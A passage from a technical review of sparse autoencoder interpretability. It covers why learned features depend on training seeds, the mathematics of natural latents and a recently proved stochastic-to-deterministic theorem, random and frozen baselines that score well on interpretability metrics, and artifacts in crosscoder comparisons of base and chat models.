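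Brzozowski and Chung point out that all the archetypal runs used the same cluster centres and started each direction exactly at one of them, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. In tests on Pythia 160M, they tracked the average cosine distance from each direction to its nearest counterpart in the other run. For archetypal SAEs with the shared start, this distance stayed at zero throughout training. When the archetypal runs started from different random points, it fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the constraint itself made the runs converge more slowly.

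The similarity score is also inflated when the activations have a large mean, because all the cluster centres then point partly along it and even unrelated ones look alike. On Pythia, the average cosine similarity between two centres was 0.36, and subtracting the mean reduced it to 0.002. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the data, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. In the published results, one common axis accounts for about 17% of the total squared length of the archetypal directions, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE, which hints at the same effect.

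Fel and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be. The limit does not shrink when both runs use the same data, and it is wide enough to allow any two dictionaries made from those data points, so it cannot explain the agreement. The archetypal dictionary is even worse at fixing codes than the TopK dictionary by the classical conditions, because its coherence is higher (0.973 compared with 0.728).

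Tying directions to data points may still help for other reasons. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether a single latent could detect each kind of object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for the TopK SAE. This test compares features with known objects, so a shared starting point cannot produce a good score by itself. The test was small, with at most 20 kinds of object and exactly one latent for each.

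### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook's L2 penalty leaves the starting points random, so the agreement it produces comes from convergence rather than a shared starting point. As the previous section described, much of the gain came from about 90% of the latents dying. The penalty removes latents that reduce the error too little to offset the penalty on their weights, and the survivors are those the data determine most strongly. The agreement therefore comes partly from the data determining the features and partly from there being fewer features to determine.

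The penalty also seems to act more on the encoder than on the directions. The directions have a fixed length of 1, so only the encoder weights can shrink. For handwritten digits, the share of all latents that passed the strict matching rule, which compares both encoder vectors and directions, rose from 1.7% to 12.5%. The share that matched by direction alone fell from 48% to 43%.

Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change the text the model generates. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but the second figure excludes the 115 of 300 features that had no valid explanation. If those count as failures, it drops to 8.0%.

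### Putting the latents in order

Another approach trains the SAE to reconstruct activations from only the first few latents, with a cutoff that changes between steps, so that the most useful latents come first. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014) introduced the idea for ordinary autoencoders. In the linear case, ordinary training fixes only the subspace that the latents span. With ordered latents and perpendicular directions, the unique best solution is the list of principal components, from largest variance to smallest. The ordering acts as a convention for choosing axes within a subspace the data already fixed.

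Wang and colleagues applied it to SAEs and state a theorem that the best ordered solution is the true dictionary, with the most frequent features first. The theorem assumes the spark condition, so at most it would resolve the ambiguity in the order of the latents, which is harmless anyway. The theorem is also false as stated. Suppose half of the inputs equal d₁ from the plane example and half equal d₃, with two latents and one active at a time. The true dictionary has no error when both latents are available and an average squared error of 0.5 when only the first is. If the two cases are equally common, the average is 0.25. A single direction halfway between d₁ and d₃ gives an error of 0.2 in both cases, so the training objective is lower for a direction that matches neither feature.

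The results were mixed. In one synthetic test, ordering raised the average similarity to the true features from 0.48 to 0.81. In another, ordered SAEs did about as well as the best alternatives. On Gemma 2 2B, the order of the features became much more consistent across seeds. Compared with Matryoshka SAEs, which use the same idea with a few nested groups, the early features of ordered SAEs agreed more across seeds, but the features agreed less across the whole dictionary.

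In a further test on Pythia 70M, Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs from the same initial weights, one on each of two different text collections. The dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.8 and almost exactly the same order. They suspect that this is because the later latents hardly move during training. If so, much of the match comes from the shared initial weights, not from what the SAEs learned.

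### Combining several runs

Gadgil and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, combine SAEs with different seeds into an ensemble. The simplest version keeps all the latents from every run. This covers more features, but it does not make any of them better determined, and it increases the number of codes that could represent the same input. If three runs each learned a feature for percent signs, the combined dictionary has three nearly identical directions, and any of them could represent a percent sign.

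Other methods make the runs influence each other. Jedryszek and Crook describe Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features, in the hope that shared features are more likely to be real. But once the loss rewards agreement, the runs are no longer independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the same amount between separate runs. Jedryszek and Crook also mention a method that retrains an SAE in cycles and ends with 197 features that persist throughout. It carries the encoder vectors of selected features from one cycle to the next and freezes them, so the method itself causes some of the persistence.

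The pooled dictionary of Gerasimov and colleagues avoids this problem at the selection stage, because its reappearance counts come from independent runs. But two new SAEs that start from the same pool would agree for the same reason two archetypal SAEs do, so a fair comparison would need two pools from separate sets of seeds.

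## Removing noise from a latent variable: natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for a condition that a learner can check in its own model, without comparing separate training runs to see which latents recur. They consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knows the value of his latent can work out hers.

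She can't be sure of this if Bob's latent can be anything, because it could be a constant. Wentworth and Lorell therefore assume that each learner's latent accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. This rules out a constant unless X₁ and X₂ are independent.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of the same person, taken on different days, and the latent L is the person's identity. L is a natural latent if it has two properties. One is mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given L. For someone who already knows who the person is, the first photograph gives no further help in predicting the second. The other is redundancy, which means that either photograph alone reveals as much about L as the two together. Three errors measure how far a latent falls short, in bits:

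- The mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|L), the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given L.
- The redundancy errors are I(L;X₁|X₂) and I(L;X₂|X₁), the information about L that each photograph adds to the other.

An approximate natural latent is one for which all three errors are small.

Besides noise, these conditions exclude some information that the data determine. The first photograph may clearly show that the person is smiling, but if people smile on some days and not on others, the second photograph provides little evidence of that smile. A latent for the smile in the first photograph then fails redundancy. Whether a latent meets the conditions also depends on how one divides the data. If X₁ and X₂ were the left and right halves of a single photograph, the smile could be part of a natural latent, because both halves of the mouth show it.

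### Two batches of coin tosses

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example is a coin of unknown bias, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Someone tosses the coin 1,000 times (X₁) and then another 1,000 times (X₂). The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias has a mediation error of zero.

Its redundancy errors are surprisingly large. One batch gives about 4.4 bits of information about the bias and two give about 4.9, so each error is about 0.5 bits. Longer batches don't reduce the errors, because doubling the number of tosses always adds about half a bit. But they do share more information (about 3.9 bits for batches of 1,000), so the errors shrink relative to the shared information.

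The bias is not the best natural latent by this measure. Suppose the coin is tossed another 1,000 times, and let L be the number of heads in this third batch. The three batches are interchangeable, so the three errors are equal. Each is ½ log₂(4/3), or about 0.21 bits, for a total of 0.62 bits, compared with 1.0 for the bias. L reflects the bias plus noise from the third batch that is unrelated to X₁ and X₂. So a latent can have a lower total error by containing more noise.

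### Appended noise

Noise can also enter without changing the errors at all. Let N be a string of coin flips that is independent of X₁, X₂ and L, and append it to the latent to make L′ = (L, N). The mediation error stays the same because N says nothing about the data. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(L′;X₁|X₂) = I(L;X₁|X₂) + I(N;X₁|X₂,L),

and the last term is zero because N is independent of everything else. The other redundancy error stays the same for the same reason. L′ is therefore exactly as natural as L, even if N is a million bits long.

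This works only if N is independent of the data. Suppose N comes from a seed's table, like the stored coin flips in the first section, with one bit for every possible pair (X₁, X₂). Someone who knows only X₂ and L usually can't look up this bit, but someone who also knows X₁ can. If many values of X₁ are still possible, N raises I(L;X₁|X₂) by almost 1 bit.

The deterministic version of the conditions rules out appended noise. It keeps the mediation error but replaces the redundancy errors with the conditional entropies H(L|X₁) and H(L|X₂), so each piece of data must determine the latent almost completely. Appending N adds H(N) bits to each of these entropies. Natural latents in the original sense are called stochastic. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because I(L;X₁|X₂) is at most H(L|X₂).

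The table compares six latents for the two batches of tosses, in bits. Each redundancy column gives the sum of the two errors.

| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy, stochastic | Redundancy, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether heads won the first batch | 2.9 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Share of heads in the first batch, in 16 equal bands | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Exact number of heads in the first batch | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
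| The bias | 0 | 1.0 | Infinite |
| Number of heads in a third batch | 0.2 | 0.4 | 12.2 |

The bias fails the deterministic test because it is a real number with infinitely many digits, and 1,000 tosses determine only the first few. Rounding the bias into bands helps, but the result depends on how many bands there are. With two, the latent leaves out most of what the batches share, and with 1,001 it includes digits that can't be determined from the second batch. Sixteen bands give a total error of about 1.3 bits, close to the lowest possible with equal bands.

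### What each version guarantees

Let L be Alice's latent and M be Bob's. The uncertainty about L that remains for someone who knows M satisfies

H(L|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(L|X₁) + H(L|X₂).

To see why, we can suppose that this person also learns X₁. Their remaining uncertainty about L is then at most H(L|X₁). The uncertainty that X₁ removes has two possible sources: information about X₂ that M does not provide, which is at most I(X₁;X₂|M), and information about L that X₂ does not provide, which is at most H(L|X₂).

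If Alice's latent is deterministic and natural, the last two terms are small. The first term is small because Bob's latent has to explain the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Bob's latent therefore nearly determines Alice's, however much noise Bob's contains.

In the coin example, let L record whether heads won the first batch. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about L. If Bob's latent is the bias, the other two terms are zero, so the bias also leaves at most 0.058 bits. The best guess of L from the bias is therefore wrong at most 3% of the time. The general form of their theorem includes the larger redundancy error twice, so its bound is 0.12 bits.

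They also prove that no other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since it explains everything X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. These two requirements are the deterministic redundancy conditions.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* also uses this argument to show that a deterministic natural latent is the smallest latent that mediates, because every other mediator nearly determines it. It is also the largest latent that one can compute from either piece of data alone. If Alice and Bob each have one, each latent is nearly a function of the other, so the two latents are equivalent up to relabelling.

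The stochastic version guarantees less. If the errors are zero, Alice's and Bob's latents contain the same information about the data, but each may also contain its own noise. For example, if both use the person's identity and each appends a private coin flip, neither latent is a function of the other. The accompanying blog post, also called *Natural Latents*, says that an earlier draft of the paper used stochastic latents and needed an awkward caveat throughout.

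Both guarantees also assume that the learners make identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that nearly identical predictions are not enough, which seriously limits how the theory applies to real training runs. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be strings of a million random bits. Alice believes that they are unrelated, while Bob believes there is a 1% chance that X₂ is a copy of X₁. If the strings are unrelated, Bob's predictions are worse than Alice's by only 0.015 bits per pair. Alice needs no latent, but Bob's natural latent is blank when the strings differ and contains the whole string when they match, so he expects it to carry about 10,000 bits.

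### Why the exact case is easy

A stochastic natural latent is easier to find, but only a deterministic one guarantees translation between learners. So it would be useful to know that a good deterministic natural latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does.

This is true when the errors are exactly zero. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are random 20-bit strings that share their first ten bits and are otherwise independent. The possible pairs fall into 1,024 blocks, one for each value of the shared bits. Zero redundancy error means that changing one string while keeping the other fixed cannot change the distribution of L. Such changes can turn any pair in a block into any other, so L has the same distribution throughout the block. Anything L contains beyond the block's label is therefore noise, and the label, here the ten shared bits, is a deterministic natural latent.

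A small amount of noise in the data merges the blocks. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives the example of a fair bit X₁ and a copy X₂ that has a 1% chance of being replaced by a fresh random bit. The noise makes every pair of values possible, so there is only one block and its label carries no information. The exactly shared content falls from 1 bit to 0, although the mutual information is still 0.955 bits. Real data nearly always contain some noise, so the result is useful only if it holds for approximate latents.

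### A proof that failed

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate version. The proof had to show that if all three stochastic errors are at most ε, then some latent has all three deterministic errors within a small multiple of ε, such as 2ε or 3ε. That August they published their own proof, with a multiple of 9, under the title *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists".

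The proof had two stages. The first replaced L with a resampled latent, drawn from the distribution of L given X₁ alone. Because the draw does not use X₂, one of the new latent's redundancy errors is exactly zero. A supporting theorem was meant to show that the other errors could grow by at most a fixed factor. The second stage took the best latents that satisfy one redundancy condition perfectly and showed that merging some of their values makes them deterministic.

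Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen set out to improve the factor of 9 and, after about 20 hours, found a fatal flaw in the proof of the supporting theorem, which they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. The proof approximated a KL divergence by the first terms of a series, which is accurate only when the ratio of the two distributions is close to 1. Scaling down the difference between the distributions was meant to ensure this, but the proof scaled down the probabilities too, so the ratio never approached 1.

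Harwood and Gillen's counterexamples put almost all the probability on a single outcome. Lorell had seen similar ones in his tests and taken them for rounding errors. He helped Harwood and Gillen strengthen the counterexamples until the error grew without limit, so the step would have failed with any larger factor.

That October, Lorell proved that resampling does work if one measures the errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Each new error is then at most five times the sum of the old ones. This repaired the first stage for that measure, but left the original conjecture open.

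The counterexamples showed that one step of the proof fails, but the conjecture remained plausible. Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for cases where the best deterministic latent is much worse than the best stochastic one. In the most extreme result that they trusted, the deterministic latent's total error was about 1.82 times the stochastic latent's.

One can check this figure by hand. Let X₁ be a fair bit and let X₂ be the same bit, flipped with probability 0.11, so that the two share 0.5 bits of information. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.5, L = X₁ has a redundancy error of 0.5, and no function of the two bits has a lower total error. A random latent can have a lower total. If the bits agree, let L equal their common value with probability 0.95 and the opposite value otherwise. If they disagree, let L be a coin flip. The mediation error is then 0.07 and each redundancy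 error is about 0.10, for a total of 0.275, which is lower than 0.5 by a factor of 1.82.

Harwood and Gillen also tried to prove the conjecture using only three candidates: a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂. One of these is optimal in the example above, but a reader pointed out that they are not always enough. For the two 20-bit strings that share 10 bits, each of the three has an error of 10 bits, while the shared bits are a perfect natural latent.

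### The theorem of August 2026

Lorell released a proof of the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. The proof is in Lean, so a computer has checked every step. The formal statement could still fail to mean what its author intended, which is a real risk when an AI writes the proof. But another researcher had already written a formal statement of the conjecture independently and without AI, and was able to derive that statement from Lorell's files.

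The theorem states that there is a constant C with the following property. For any X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of the pair (X₁, X₂) such that every latent L satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂|L) + I(L;X₁|X₂) + I(L;X₂|X₁)].

The left side is the total deterministic error of Γ, and the right side is C times the total stochastic error of L. C does not depend on the distribution or on how many values X₁ and X₂ can take, and the same Γ works for every L.

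Γ contains no noise, because the data determine it. It is also nearly contained in any good stochastic latent. Putting Γ in place of Alice's latent and L in place of Bob's in the earlier inequality gives

H(Γ|L) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|L) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂),

and all three terms on the right are small when the errors of L are small enough. In this sense, the theorem shows that one can remove the noise from a stochastic natural latent and still have a natural latent.

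Lorell's first proof gave C = 1,771. Later versions reduced it to 698 and then to 96. The best lower bound so far is 1.948, and Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5. A separate Lean proof, written mostly by OpenAI's GPT-5.6, extends the result to more than two pieces of data, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

The theorem also bounds the individual errors that the bounty concerned, but with a larger factor. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their total is at most 3ε. With C = 96, each deterministic error is then at most 288ε, far above the 2ε or 3ε that Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for.

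A constant factor this large also makes the theorem's bound uninformative for many distributions. A constant latent always has a total error of I(X₁;X₂), so the bound improves on it only when the stochastic errors total less than about 1% of the information that X₁ and X₂ share. For the two batches of coin tosses, the third batch has a total error of 0.62 bits, and the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 60 bits. A constant latent has a total error of 3.9 bits, and the sixteen bands have 1.3 bits.

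### Why the theorem bounds a sum

One reader who discussed the proof wanted a version in which Γ mediates at least as well as L and its redundancy errors are bounded by a multiple of L's. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, found a counterexample to this version.

The counterexample uses a binary channel like the one above, where X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy that is flipped with probability q. Write h(q) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The two bits share 1 − h(q) bits of information. Let L equal X₁ with probability λ and be blank otherwise, with an independent coin making the choice. The errors of L are

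- mediation: (1 − λ)(1 − h(q)), because a blank leaves all the shared information unexplained
- redundancy: λh(q) for I(L;X₁|X₂), and zero for I(L;X₂|X₁).

Any function Γ of the two bits that mediates at least as well must vary, because a constant has a mediation error of 1 − h(q), which is slightly too high for any positive λ. The four possible pairs form a ring, 00, 01, 11, 10, in which neighbours share one bit. If Γ differs between two neighbours, the bit they share doesn't determine Γ, and this adds ½h(q) to the redundancy errors. A function that varies must change at least twice around the ring, so its redundancy errors total at least h(q).

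The redundancy error of L is λh(q), so the ratio is at least 1/λ and grows without bound as λ shrinks. With q = 0.11 and λ = 0.01, L has a mediation error of 0.495 and a redundancy error of 0.005, while any function that mediates as well as L does has redundancy errors of at least 0.5, 100 times as large.

The failure occurs because the limit on mediation error rules out a constant that exceeds it by only 0.005 bits. When the theorem adds the errors together, that excess makes almost no difference, and the constant and L both have a total of 0.5. A stochastic latent can use a coin to choose between a constant and X₁ and so reach any mixture of their errors. A deterministic latent has to be a constant, X₁, or some other function of the data.

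### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem compares the best deterministic latent with the best stochastic one, and both may be poor. In the channel with q = 0.11, the best latent Harwood and Gillen's search found has a total error of 0.275 bits, more than half of the 0.5 bits that X₁ and X₂ share. Anyone using the theorem must first show that the data have a good stochastic natural latent. Grouping the data into larger pieces may help. Wentworth and Lorell note that their error bounds are poor when each of 1,000 die rolls counts as a separate observation, and recommend comparing the first 500 rolls with the last 500.

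The theorem also does not cover training. Training a network to minimise reconstruction error does not ensure that its latents satisfy the redundancy conditions, and a VAE's latents may describe details that appear in only one part of an image. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited bandwidth will often represent natural latents, because these are the smallest mediators. The mathematics does not prove this conjecture.

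The proof does not give a practical way to compute Γ. If the data can take only finitely many values, one could in principle try every function of the pair, which means trying every way of grouping the possible pairs. If X₁ and X₂ have three values each, there are nine pairs and 21,147 ways to group them. With four values each, there are about 10 billion groupings, and an image has far more possible values. Lorell lists a constructive proof among his next goals, along with a smaller constant and an argument simple enough for people to follow.

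## How undetermined content misleads interpretability claims

Researchers use learned latents to claim, for example, that a latent stands for a concept, that a network has certain features and no others, that two networks share features, or that changing a latent shows what it does. Chance can make any of these claims false, even if every measurement behind it is correct.

| Claim | How sampling noise can mislead | How seed dependence can mislead |
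|---|---|---|
| This latent means C | One set of draws shows a pattern that the next set lacks | The latent is an arbitrary mixture, or a random response that repeats every time |
| The model has these features and no others | Noise hides a latent's content | Each training run omits different features |
| These models or layers share features | Noise makes matching codes look different | A shared seed creates matches, and different seeds hide them |
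| Changing this latent shows what it does | The output would have varied without the change | The effect belongs to a direction that another run would not have learned |

Sampling noise is the smaller problem, because averaging over repeated encodings removes it and ordinary SAEs have none.

### Explaining the latents of a random network

The usual evidence for a latent's meaning is an automatic explanation. One language model reads texts on which the latent fires and writes a short description, and a judge model uses the description to predict where the latent fires in other texts. A high score on these predictions means the description is accurate. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score also means the network has learned something.

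They trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- the model as it was before training
- a control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of every token's embedding.

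The evaluation scored 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one.

In the control, the same word gets a new random vector each time it appears, so there is no consistent pattern to describe. Random weights stay fixed, so the same word always produces a similar response. Explanation scores can therefore detect noise that changes at every encoding, but not randomness that a seed fixed in advance.

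Another measurement did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated it most and calculated the entropy of its activation across tokens, which is 0 for a latent that fires on only one token. In the trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents were becoming more abstract. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise like this. But high entropy alone does not show abstraction, because the control had high entropy in every layer.

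Most replies in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* blamed the scoring method. Latents that fire on a single token still appear in a network with random weights, and they are the easiest to explain because "fires on this word" is a simple rule for a judge to apply. One commenter pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had tested a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. The researchers found many single-token features but could make little sense of the rest.

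Dictionary size may also have helped the random networks. The SAEs had 64 latents per activation dimension. For the largest Pythia model, that is 262,144 latents, or about five per token in its vocabulary. The smallest model's SAEs had 32,768, fewer than one per token.

These single-token latents track real features of the input, because a random network preserves much of its input's structure. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sparse sum with the same code z but new directions. An SAE can then recover z, so a latent that fires on "span" does track that word. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned this feature in training.

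Random networks can also create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, SAEs could encode the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs contained real features. Latents learned from the noise outputs would mostly reflect the network's random weights. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

### How much a random dictionary can reconstruct

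Reconstruction quality is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and added about 20 of them to make each activation. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and sparsity, and counted a true feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

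In a realistic setting, where some features were far more frequent than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, so they account for a larger share of firings than of features. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%.

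When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types of SAE recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200) and still explained about 67% of the variance. Frequency cannot explain this difference. Since TopK found the features in the same data, the data do determine them, and the other SAEs must have failed in training.

An SAE can reconstruct much of its input with the wrong directions because it has many to choose from. In 100 dimensions, 20 random directions can reconstruct on average 20% of a vector's squared length. The 20 best-aligned of 3,200 random directions reconstruct about two thirds, nearly the same share as the SAEs that found almost no true features.

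The same calculation works for real activations because it holds for any vector. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, with 160 active at a time. The calculation predicts that a random dictionary of this size will explain about 43% of the variance. When they froze the dictionary at random directions and trained only the rest of a BatchTopK SAE, the SAE explained 43%. For Llama 3 8B, the calculation predicts 31%, and they measured 27%.

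### Quality scores for frozen SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three kinds whose training was restricted. The first had a frozen random dictionary. The second had a nearly frozen dictionary, in which each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third had a frozen random encoder, so training could change only the dictionary and the thresholds at which latents fire.

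The random baselines scored 0.87 on automatic explanation, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs. On probing, which means predicting a concept such as a person's profession from the single most informative latent, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. On causal editing, which means changing one fact about a subject by changing its latents, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

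These figures come from more than one baseline. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. Its frozen dictionary has random directions drawn to match the activations' covariance.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nearly frozen dictionary | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
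| Frozen dictionary | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen dictionary does well on probing but badly on editing, and the nearly frozen one does the reverse. No baseline matches the trained SAE on every task.

A frozen dictionary is also a lenient comparison for explanation and probing, because both tests depend only on when a latent fires. The encoder determines that, and it was still trained in these SAEs. The frozen encoder is a stricter baseline, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an explanation score above 0.7, and its probing score was 0.08 below the trained SAE's.

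Even so, 30% is high for latents that respond to random directions. A language model gives similar texts similar activations, so a latent that fires only when the activation points strongly in one random direction can pick out a coherent group of texts, though which group depends on the random seed. Some of the 73,728 latents will also match a probe's target concept by chance, and training the probe will select them.

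Training can still move the directions in the nearly frozen dictionary partway toward real features. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has almost no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with any starting direction, but a latent can be useful without such a close match. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so partial alignment cannot explain most of the performance.

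Some of the gaps are too small to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different evaluation seeds. From the spread, he calculated that two single scores must differ by 0.035 for one-latent probing and 0.016 for automatic explanation to count as different. If these thresholds carry over, a probing gap of 0.03 could be noise in a single comparison, but an explanation gap of 0.03 is probably real. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons over three seeds on each of three measures. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

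Changing the training seed can also change which SAE design seems best. Chanin trained four similar variants with three seeds each. On several scores, including one-latent probing, a different variant did best with each seed.

The frozen baselines show that a good score is not proof that an SAE has found the network's own features. They do not show that trained SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs.

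### Features that seem to persist across layers

Features in neighbouring layers can match because their SAEs shared a starting point, so a match does not establish that the network carries the same concept from one layer to the next. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models and suggested using them to look for features that persist across layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) did this by matching features with similar encoder and decoder weights.

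Paulo and Belrose later learned from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind that the team had initialised every SAE in the collection with the same seed. SAEs of the same size for different layers would then have started with the same directions in the same order. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the successful matching probably depended on this shared initialisation.

Korznikov and colleagues' measurements suggest how large the effect could be. A tenth of the way through training one JumpReLU SAE, the similarity between a latent's direction and its random start was typically around 0.8. If two latents with the same start both keep that similarity to it and otherwise drift in unrelated ways, their similarity to each other is 0.64. The best chance match among 16,384 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's activation space would be only about 0.08. The Gemma Scope latents had more time to move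 away from their start, because those SAEs trained on at least 4 billion tokens, compared with about 50 million at that point in the JumpReLU run.

Giving two SAEs the same starting point can make their learned directions more similar, even after full training. Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of ordinary TopK SAEs on the same activations. With random starts, the average cosine distance between matched directions was 0.433 on the vision model DINOv2 and 0.200 on Pythia 160M. When both SAEs in a pair started from the same cluster centres, the averages fell to 0.068 and 0.112, respectively.

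The matches across layers may still be meaningful. *Mechanistic Permutability* also had a language model compare the descriptions of matched features, and identical starting directions alone would not make those descriptions agree. But neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a shared start could lead two latents to the same concept when different starts would have led them to different ones. The concept would then be present in both layers, but the proportion of features that match would be too high.

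Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with different seeds can make similar models look different. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds had an average similarity of only 0.376, on a scale where an SAE compared with itself scores 1. A similarly low score between SAEs for two different models is therefore not evidence that the models differ.

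### Features that seem to belong to one model

A crosscoder compares two models by learning one dictionary for both. Each latent has a single activation but two directions, one for each model. If a latent's direction in the original model has zero length, the latent appears to represent a concept that the original model lacks. Researchers have used this method to look for concepts that a language model acquires during chat training.

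Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most of these apparently new concepts were artifacts. They compared the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder that had the usual L1 penalty. For a latent with activation f, the penalty is proportional to

f × (length of the original direction + length of the chat direction).

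This penalty can produce a false "chat-only" latent in two ways. The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.15 to the original model's, with f fixed at 1. If the penalty is 0.4 per unit of length, the best chat direction has length 0.8 and the best original direction has length 0. The latent then looks chat-only even though the concept is present in both models.

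The second is decoupling. Suppose both models represent politeness equally, with a direction of length 1 in each. One shared latent adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty. A chat-only latent and an original-only latent that always fire together also add 2, and they reconstruct the activations just as well. The loss therefore does not determine whether politeness is one shared concept or two separate ones. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in the trained crosscoder, including some with identical directions.

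Retraining with a new seed may expose decoupling, because another run could converge to the shared latent. It would not expose shrinkage, which follows from the loss and should recur in every run. A feature that reappears across seeds can therefore still be an artifact.

Minder and colleagues looked for the false cases by finding the constant that, multiplied by a latent's contribution in the chat model, best fits the original model's activations. They divided this constant by the one that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to chat, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They applied the test separately to the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, which let them tell decoupling from shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test of whether they were specific to chat.

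A BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer latents that falsely looked chat-specific. It doesn't penalize length, and it limits how many latents can be active, so a pair of latents uses two places where a shared latent uses one. Minder and colleagues confirmed the difference by adding sets of latents to the original model's activations and running the result through the later layers of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific by length closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the latents that mattered.

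### Why a missing feature is weak evidence

Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. A single SAE does not provide a complete list.

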